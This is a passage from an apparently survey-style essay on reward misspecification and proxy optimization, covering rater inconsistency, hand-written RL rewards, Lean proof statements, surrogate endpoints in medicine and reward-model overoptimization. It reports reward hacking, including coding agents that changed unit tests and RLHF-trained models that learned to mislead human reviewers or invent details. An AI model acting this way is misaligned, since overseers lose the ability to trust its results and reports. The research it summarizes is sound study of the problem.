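Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Position*, which examines two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. People rated chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

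Similar items can deserve different ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged the likely cause of each difference from the content. In their discussion they add another cause, which is that people disagree about what a word means. Repeated ratings can't reveal this, because each person may be consistent.

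| Cause | Example | Cases | What it implies about a fixed intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as careless reading | A chatbot that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 | One may exist, and more careful labels could find it |
| A preference made on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | The judgment depends on which consideration comes to mind |
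| Disagreement over a word | "Helpful" means informative to one person and supportive to another | Not measured | Each person may have one, but they are different |
| No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | There may be nothing to approximate |

They classed the remaining case as a real attitude that was not yet settled. The 25 cases are 57% of the ratings already known to be inconsistent, not of all ratings. These cases also involved content such as greetings, where little depends on the score. A person who doesn't care which greeting a chatbot uses may have a definite attitude, indifference, but express it badly on a 100-point scale. The preferences made on the spot, which mostly concerned questions about values, are fewer but more important for the fourth view.

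PluriHarms shows how much wording can matter. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of prompts equivalent, but in 17% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on the choice of raters, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent.

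Noise can push ratings in one direction when the scale has a maximum, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary noise would not. If a prompt deserves 95 out of 100, a careless rater can rate it at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so carelessness lowers the average. Fixed attitudes reported carelessly could therefore produce some of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

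### One reward, different labels

Labels can also change when the underlying reward is fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a driving game in which each move cost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. A car that collects a coin while driving away from the destination may have more points so far than a car heading straight for it, so a preference model based on points so far would rank the first car higher. A model based on the quality of decisions would rank the second higher, because heading for the destination is the better decision.

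The researchers trained some participants to follow one of these rules, with ten people in each group and 50 comparisons per person. Training in the points rule raised the share of choices that matched it from 53.7% to 75.5%. Training in the decisions rule raised its share from 68.8% to 75.4%. In another experiment, with nine people per group, agreement with the points rule rose from 54.8% to 65.2% when the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred. Asking about better decision-making did not similarly raise agreement with the decisions rule.

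Everyone had learned the same reward, so a change in labels doesn't prove that people lack a fixed target. The result also offers some support to people who want to extend the theory, since developers may be able to make their assumptions about labelers more accurate by training the labelers.

But the fixed reward existed because the researchers had supplied it. Nobody can teach labelers how many points a frank answer to a grieving user is worth. Training could also hide the lack of a preference by teaching people to apply someone else's rule consistently. Participants trained in the points rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while those trained in the decisions rule rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3.

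### Stable judgments and idealized preferences

The same experiments contain evidence against the strongest version of the fourth view. In PluriHarms, 71% of paired ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments are stable, especially when one answer is clearly better. In PRISM, 80% of similar pairs got similar scores, although the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be true if the people who rated the most pairs were also the most consistent. Bratman's theory also allows for stable intentions. He holds that people normally keep a plan unless something relevant changes, because constantly reconsidered plans would be useless for coordination.

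Another reply is that a person's idealized preferences may be definite even when their actual ones are unsettled. Someone might change their mind from day to day about which of two medical answers they prefer, but always prefer the same one after learning which is accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such informed preferences as a partial solution, suited to cases where preferences change because people learn or reason better.

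Idealization doesn't cover every case. A person who takes up an art form may come to value it, and neither the earlier nor the later preference is necessarily better informed. People's preferences can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Idealization removes gaps that come from ignorance, but it may leave those that come from conflicting values. For example, someone with complete information about two countries might still be unable to rank one that is poor but free against one that is secure but unfree.

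### A theorem for a set of acceptable answers

An intention can rule out some options without ranking the rest. Bratman describes existing plans as a "filter of admissibility" on later choices. His plan to meet a friend ruled out the afternoon limousine but left open whether he would take the taxi or the bus. For a chatbot, the target could likewise be a set of acceptable answers to each prompt, with a loss of 1 for any answer outside the set and 0 for any answer inside it.

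A consistency theorem for this target could even allow for a blurred boundary. Let η(x, y) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge accepts answer y to prompt x. Call an answer clearly unacceptable if η is at most 0.3, and assume nothing about how the other answers compare. The developer collects judgments on answers drawn from a distribution ρ, trains a classifier on them with the logistic loss, and lets the chatbot give only answers with a score above zero. If Δ is the classifier's excess logistic risk relative to the best possible function, and the chatbot produces no prompt-and-answer pair more than C times as often as ρ does, then

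P(clearly unacceptable answer) ≤ C · Δ/0.082.

As with the spam filter, giving a positive score to an answer with η of 0.3 or less adds at least 0.082 to its expected logistic loss. So the share of answers drawn from ρ that are clearly unacceptable but still get a positive score is at most Δ/0.082. The coverage factor C extends this limit to the answers the chatbot gives.

If Δ is 0.0002 and C is 20, at most 4.9% of the chatbot's answers are clearly unacceptable. The result holds even if there is no true reward and no fact about whether a frank answer is better than a gentle one. But the judges' acceptance rates must stay the same between training and use, so the developer has to keep the question and the group of judges the same. If those judges accept flattery, flattery counts as acceptable under the theorem. The guarantee is also modest, because a chatbot that gives dull but passable answers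 satisfies it.

A partial order can express more about quality. Suppose the developer keeps a set U of scoring functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing accuracy, kindness and other values. An answer fails by more than ε if some other answer scores more than ε higher under every function in U. A frank answer and a gentle one can then both pass. If each learned score is always within 0.1 of the function it approximates, an answer fails by at most 0.2 when no other answer beats it on every learned score, for the same reason as with a single hidden function.

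This requires only that people's standards be definite. People don't have to agree on how to combine them. But each function added to U makes it easier for an answer to pass. If one function measures only brevity, a one-word answer passes for every prompt, because an answer with more words can't score higher on that function.

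## Whether writing the target down closes the gap

If a chatbot's reward fails because nobody has written down what "helpful" means, a precise definition should fix it. The two-kinds view suggests this because it treats the gap between two written functions as an ordinary mathematical problem. On the one-phenomenon view, failures should continue even with an exact target, as long as the system optimizes something else. Games with a known score, programs with a test suite and theorems with a formal statement all allow a comparison of these predictions.

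### Hand-written rewards for a known target

In reinforcement learning, the exact target is often sparse, such as 1 for finishing a task and 0 for anything else. An agent that starts with random actions may almost never finish, so it has little to learn from. Developers therefore write a dense reward, which also gives points along the way. Like a surrogate loss, a dense reward replaces a written target that is hard to optimize, but there is rarely a theorem relating the two. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

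They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to set up an agent in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it counts as fed only if it has just eaten. The target is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is fed. Participants chose a reward for each of the four conditions the agent could be in.

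| Condition | Exact target | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

Any participant could have entered the exact target, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of them chose something else.

The best policy under the reward in the last column is to stay at the water and drink forever, although the reward looks sensible as a ranking of conditions. This policy earns 0.3 a step, or about 60 points in total, and the agent never eats. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's version, a round trip earns 0.3 on each step out, 1 on each of the ten or so steps before thirst returns, and −1 on each step back. That averages at most about 0.13 a step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way out.

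Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some placement of the food and water. Eleven of those rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, so a designer who tested only that layout would have missed the error. Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to the way people thought about reward. Most participants (83%) rated how good each condition was at a given moment, and only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time.

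Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward produced 138,092 fed steps over training and the submitted one produced 1,031. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by the results they produced. When they changed only how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one.

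These results support the one-phenomenon view, since people produced bad proxies for a target they could have typed in. But the written target also made the failures easy to find, because the researchers could compute the best policy under each reward and count how often an agent following it was fed. They acknowledge that their method would not readily apply to tasks where the target is hard to specify.

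Writing the target down also makes it possible to prove things about it. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on how to add extra rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts each later step. Over T steps, the discounted extras cancel in pairs and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end, every policy that starts in the same state gets the same total extra reward, so the ranking of policies can't change. In the grid world, with γ close to 1, this means adding a reward of 0.3 when the agent quenches its thirst and subtracting it when thirst returns, so the agent gains almost nothing by staying at the water.

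### Repairing a reward with preferences

When a hand-written reward fails, its designer usually watches the agent, edits the reward and tries again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates the editing by learning a correction, g, to add to the original reward.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between runs of this policy and runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice.
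3. Fit g to all the preferences so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss and two penalties. Where the original reward ranked a pair of runs correctly, a penalty keeps g near zero on both. Where it ranked them wrongly, a penalty keeps g near zero on the better run, so that the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The penalties suit reward functions that overrate bad behavior, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual error. The penalties shrink over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

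The method was tested on four simulated tasks whose original rewards had led to bad policies. In one, automated cars rewarded for average speed had learned to block a highway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In another, a reward that prioritized lowering the cost of insulin treatment had led to a policy that sacrificed the patient's health. The repaired rewards led to policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. With the same number of preferences, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch.

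Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a simpler setting. They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. If it did worse, the latest comparisons would favor the reference policy's runs, the corrected reward would have to match those comparisons, and training would have moved to a different policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover every pair of runs and always favor the run with the better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a strong assumption for their experiments.

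In those experiments, a program rather than a person generated each preference from the task's true reward, which the researchers had written down. The results therefore show that comparisons based on a written target can help repair a faulty reward, but they leave open whether people's comparisons would do the same for an intention nobody has written down. Even with a written target, much longer training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the policy worse.

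### Programs that pass their tests

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite recent reports of coding agents that changed unit tests to improve their results, which suggests that a reward can be exploited even when a computer checks the result. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They conclude that learning systems often "give you what you asked for but not what you wanted", and that large models trained on internet text have not solved the problem. Because the accounts were curated, they show that such failures occur in many settings but can't be used to estimate how often.

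Even if the written target is the right output on every input and nobody can tamper with the tests, passing the tests is only a proxy for meeting the target, and it becomes a weaker proxy as the system tries more programs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 0.00004 probability of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. If a system tries a million such programs, about 43 of them will pass. With 2,000 tests, the expected number falls to 0.002, so a developer can offset a wider search by adding tests. This calculation assumes the programs don't depend on the tests. If training reuses the same tests, or the model can read them, a program can pass them all and be wrong on every other input.

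A proof removes this problem because it covers every input. In *Lean*, a March talk, de Moura (2026) described a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every input.

What "correct" means depends on the statement. A natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement but is useless. The developer could add that every file must get shorter, but no program can do that and still recover the originals, because there are fewer short files than long ones, so two originals would have to share a compressed version. The developer wants the program to shorten the kinds of files people actually have, which is much harder to write as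 a formula.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, in which people or AI systems write mathematics that a computer can check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust a proof's author, however long the proof is. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. The kernel does not check whether the theorem is stated as its author meant it.

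Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural way to write the theorem is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake.

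A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone writes instead that for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = N makes this true, because p is then not greater than N. Lean would accept this one-line proof, even though it uses no facts about primes.

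An expert can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some are very long. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases.

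The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, according to Xena, is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does rule out some errors. If the formal list left out a group, the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition loose enough to cover groups it should not would make the theorem easier to prove. If a system earns reward for accepted proofs and also writes its own statements, the reward favors errors of that kind.

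OpenAI released a set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Xena's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished. The mismatch in Paper 194 doesn't count against its proof, but a reader would be wrong to think that "checked in Lean" covers the whole conjecture.

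By contrast, a narrower formal statement can be enough to settle a problem. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a Lean proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. OpenAI's accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many, but one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

These cases show both gaps that Krentsel and colleagues distinguished in software: the evaluation gap, between the training signal and the written target, and the requirement gap, between the written target and the intention. A checker can close the evaluation gap, because a system rewarded only for accepted proofs of a fixed statement can't earn reward with a false proof unless the checker has a bug. The checker doesn't close the requirement gap, but mathematicians can often do so by reading the statement, because they share a precise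 idea of the theorem they want. Chatbot users have no such shared idea of a helpful answer.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Even if a developer could in principle write down everything people want, the text might be impossibly long. Marklund and colleagues try to put a lower limit on its length. They consider an agent that maximizes a proxy reward, and count how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the outcome to be safe.

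Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting in ignorance. An agent that acts without any information about the world or the true reward is mostly harmless. For example, a robot with random settings just falls over. Let V₀ be the best average true reward such an agent can get. A highly capable agent that maximizes an unrelated reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward, and they assume that the result is usually much worse. Let V̄ be the average true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes the best reward chosen in ignorance, and let σ̄ be the standard deviation of that true reward. They call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

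To avoid catastrophe, the proxy r̂ and the true reward r* must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. The function d(a ‖ b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For each outcome, there is a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about in a given environment. Averaging this probability over the environments the agent might face gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

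A simple case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose each possible outcome is randomly assigned one of a million labels, and only the outcomes with one particular label turn out to be allowed. The developer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which label that is. The agent will bring about the allowed outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first among those with each label. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the top one must be safe at least half the time, this requires about 4 bits per label, or 4 million bits in total.

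The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it.
- The developer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never corrects it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true reward of each outcome is independent of the reward of every other outcome, and of which outcomes the agent can reach.

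Four million bits is only half a megabyte. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so supplying that many bits through comparisons alone would take at least four million of them, but a reward model can also get information from the text its underlying language model trained on. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger number for a coding agent. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

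This estimate is questionable. The formula counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which is far fewer than the bits needed to write one out unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. They might be that rare among all conceivable records, since nearly all of those are gibberish, but then a short rule against gibberish would save most of the bits. The theorem's independence assumption excludes short rules, because under it the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so what people want effectively cannot be summarized.

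Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that each have a single reward, independent of the other groups' rewards. They argue that the bound could stay just as large, because a whole group may be as hard to reach as a single member if similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. Real preferences also have patterns that connect very different outcomes. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another, whatever else happens there. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

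The result is most useful for identifying which targets people can write down. Krentsel and colleagues' 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but a formula of a few symbols gives the right answer for all of them. Writing down the target closes the gap there because the intention has a short description. The theorem can't establish whether "helpful" has a description short enough to write, because that depends on facts about people.

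Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for weaker optimization. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimization pressure that together do better than V₀. A KL penalty like the one in RLHF controls the pressure. The theorem doesn't show that a developer's existing proxy is one that works, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want after it starts work, which would drop the assumption of a fixed proxy.

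### Targets written in prose

Developers can also write the target in ordinary language and leave a model to interpret it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 revision, which organizes the guidance around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and showing care. The company wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend.

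A prose target can be far shorter than a formula with the same scope. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has already learned a good deal about what people mean by "honest" or "care", so the text doesn't have to define them. A compression program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy a formal requirement to recover the original, but hardly any reader would call it "a useful compression program".

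The drawback of a prose target is that nobody can calculate it. Two models, or two people, may read the same paragraph differently, and consistency theorems can't be applied without a loss function. To train a model on the text, a developer needs people or another model to judge how well each answer follows it, and those judgments are a proxy with the same weaknesses as other reward models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the revised Spec. So a prose target can leave a gap between the training signal and the text, and another between the text and the intention.

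OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundational value, which refers to what people intend without describing it. This avoids the risk of writing the wrong formula, because the text stays correct whatever people turn out to want. But it gives developers no independent way to check whether a model has understood what people want, and it doesn't settle cases where people haven't decided. If a grieving user asks whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved their cat, honesty and care may favor different answers, and the model, rather than the developer, has to judge which to give.

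Examples could narrow the possible readings, as labeled comparisons do for a reward model. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations all support the same answer. An answer supported by both honesty and care is compatible with any weighting of the two. To show how it wants a model to weigh them, OpenAI would need examples in which they conflict, and it would first have to decide those cases itself.

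## Measuring the gap when the target is unwritten

Developers who can't write down a target can still try to measure how far a system falls short of it. Medicine has long relied on this kind of measurement. The outcomes patients care about, such as stroke or death, are precisely defined, but no theorem ties them to a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure, so researchers have to establish the relationship from data.

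### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

In the late 1960s, hospitals began monitoring patients' hearts continuously. Doctors watched for premature ventricular complexes, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, because they thought they might lead to a fatal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated the extra beats for two decades without evidence that this helped.

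The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took heart attack survivors whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

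In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome. The treatment must affect both S and T, S must predict T, and

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. Extra heartbeats fail this test for the CAST drugs. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, so if the drugs had affected survival only by reducing extra beats, the treated group would have had fewer deaths. It had more deaths, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

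Checking Prentice's criterion takes data on the outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary, and the result applies only to the treatment tested. Researchers therefore also compare many past trials, plotting the treatment's effect on the surrogate in each trial against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, they can use a new treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome, with a margin of error. A correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients is not enough, because it doesn't show how the outcome changes when a drug changes the surrogate. Even when the points fit a line well, the prediction may be wrong if the new drug works by a different mechanism from the earlier ones.

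Outcome trial results have limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's warning from heart attack survivors to people with heart conditions the trial didn't study.

Researchers could discover the mistake about extra beats because deaths are unambiguous and easy to count. They also needed a placebo group and enough patients. Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry describes an earlier pilot study that compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, too few to show an effect on deaths. With 100 patients in each group, CAST's death rates would produce about eight deaths on a drug and three or four on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

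They also had to treat deaths as the result that mattered. In a small trial of another drug, lorcainide, 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that the investigators nevertheless called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic. Among patients who were still alive and could be tested in the sixth week, 8% of those on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% of those on placebo.

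### Gold reward models

Researchers can't count helpfulness directly, as they can count deaths. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the truth, and used them to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized answers against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

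The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using only results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

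On the best-of-N curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, the gain is gone by 16. On the reinforcement learning curve, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain is gone at e times that distance, so a peak at 4 nats would mean no gain at about 30. KL distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. The reinforcement learning formula also fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

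Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence when the policy was five times as large. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it gave no better gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never have fallen. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

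### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to DPO and similar methods. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeating the whole process, with the gold model labeling the latest policy's answers in each round. The decline shrank from round to round, especially when the researchers kept the labels from all earlier rounds. However, the gains from repetition diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

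Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of labels can support. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

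σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit, and adding labels raises it very slowly. A developer with 600 comparisons would need 360,000 to double log M, and this would raise the square root by only 41%.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They found the best score for each proxy by trying many values of N and checking the gold score, which a chatbot's developer can't see. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

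The gold score doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a proxy's score gain that was missing from the scores of two gold models. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 0.8, that share is 60%. In their reinforcement learning runs the share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score leveled off and hardly declined afterward. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

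### The gold model is itself a written target

Anyone with a copy of a gold model can compute its score for any answer. These experiments therefore measure the gap between two written functions, much like the gap between the hinge loss and the error rate. They don't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. OpenAI also notes that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, but doesn't pursue the issue.

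Researchers accept this limitation because people are too expensive and too slow to score answers throughout training, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains. But gold models are imperfect stand-ins for people. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of the human preferences in its validation data. In *DualEval* (2026), two other reward models picked the answer that people preferred in 57% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model and the subject. People often disagree, so no model could reach 100%. More seriously, an average over ordinary answers doesn't show how well the gold model judges the unusual answers that optimization produces.

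The gold model and the proxy may also share mistakes, since both are neural networks trained on similar text. If both overrate confident answers, training will make the chatbot more confident, both scores will rise, and the experiment will show no gap. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using gold models from two families and checking them against judges from a third. The judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs, but they were also language models and could share the gold models' mistakes.

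They also found failures that the average gold score hardly reflected, because they tested for them separately. Alongside the ordinary prompts, they asked the policies 300 simple factual questions. One policy answered 35% correctly before training and only 2% afterwards, because it had learned to explain how to look things up instead of answering. Policies trained against a different proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies at least 97% of the time. Yet on the ordinary prompts, the gold score never ended more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

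Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replaced the gold model with people. They used datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. If optimization gives more weight to items with high proxy scores, they prove that for a small KL divergence the average human rating rises by about

A√KL + B·KL.

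This has the same form as the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Here, though, anyone with enough ratings can estimate A and B before optimizing. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, a divergence of 0.1 nats would raise the average human rating by about 0.22 standard deviations, plus the correction from B.

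Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than simpler formulas did. But they tested only divergences up to 0.1 nats. Even choosing the better-scoring of two answers gives 0.19 nats, and the declines that Gao and colleagues studied occurred at several nats. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, the gain, measured with another reward model, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same divergence.

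### Closer checks and how they fail

A developer could ask experts to review the trained chatbot's answers, wait to see what happens to the people who use those answers, or collect users' complaints. All three measure the intended target more closely than a gold model's score does, but training can make each of them less reliable.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human review on tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and could earn more by judging correctly. Training changed the reviewers' judgments considerably, with hardly any change in how often the models were right.

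| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in reviewers' approval | Reviewers' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | A model of votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading questions | A model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

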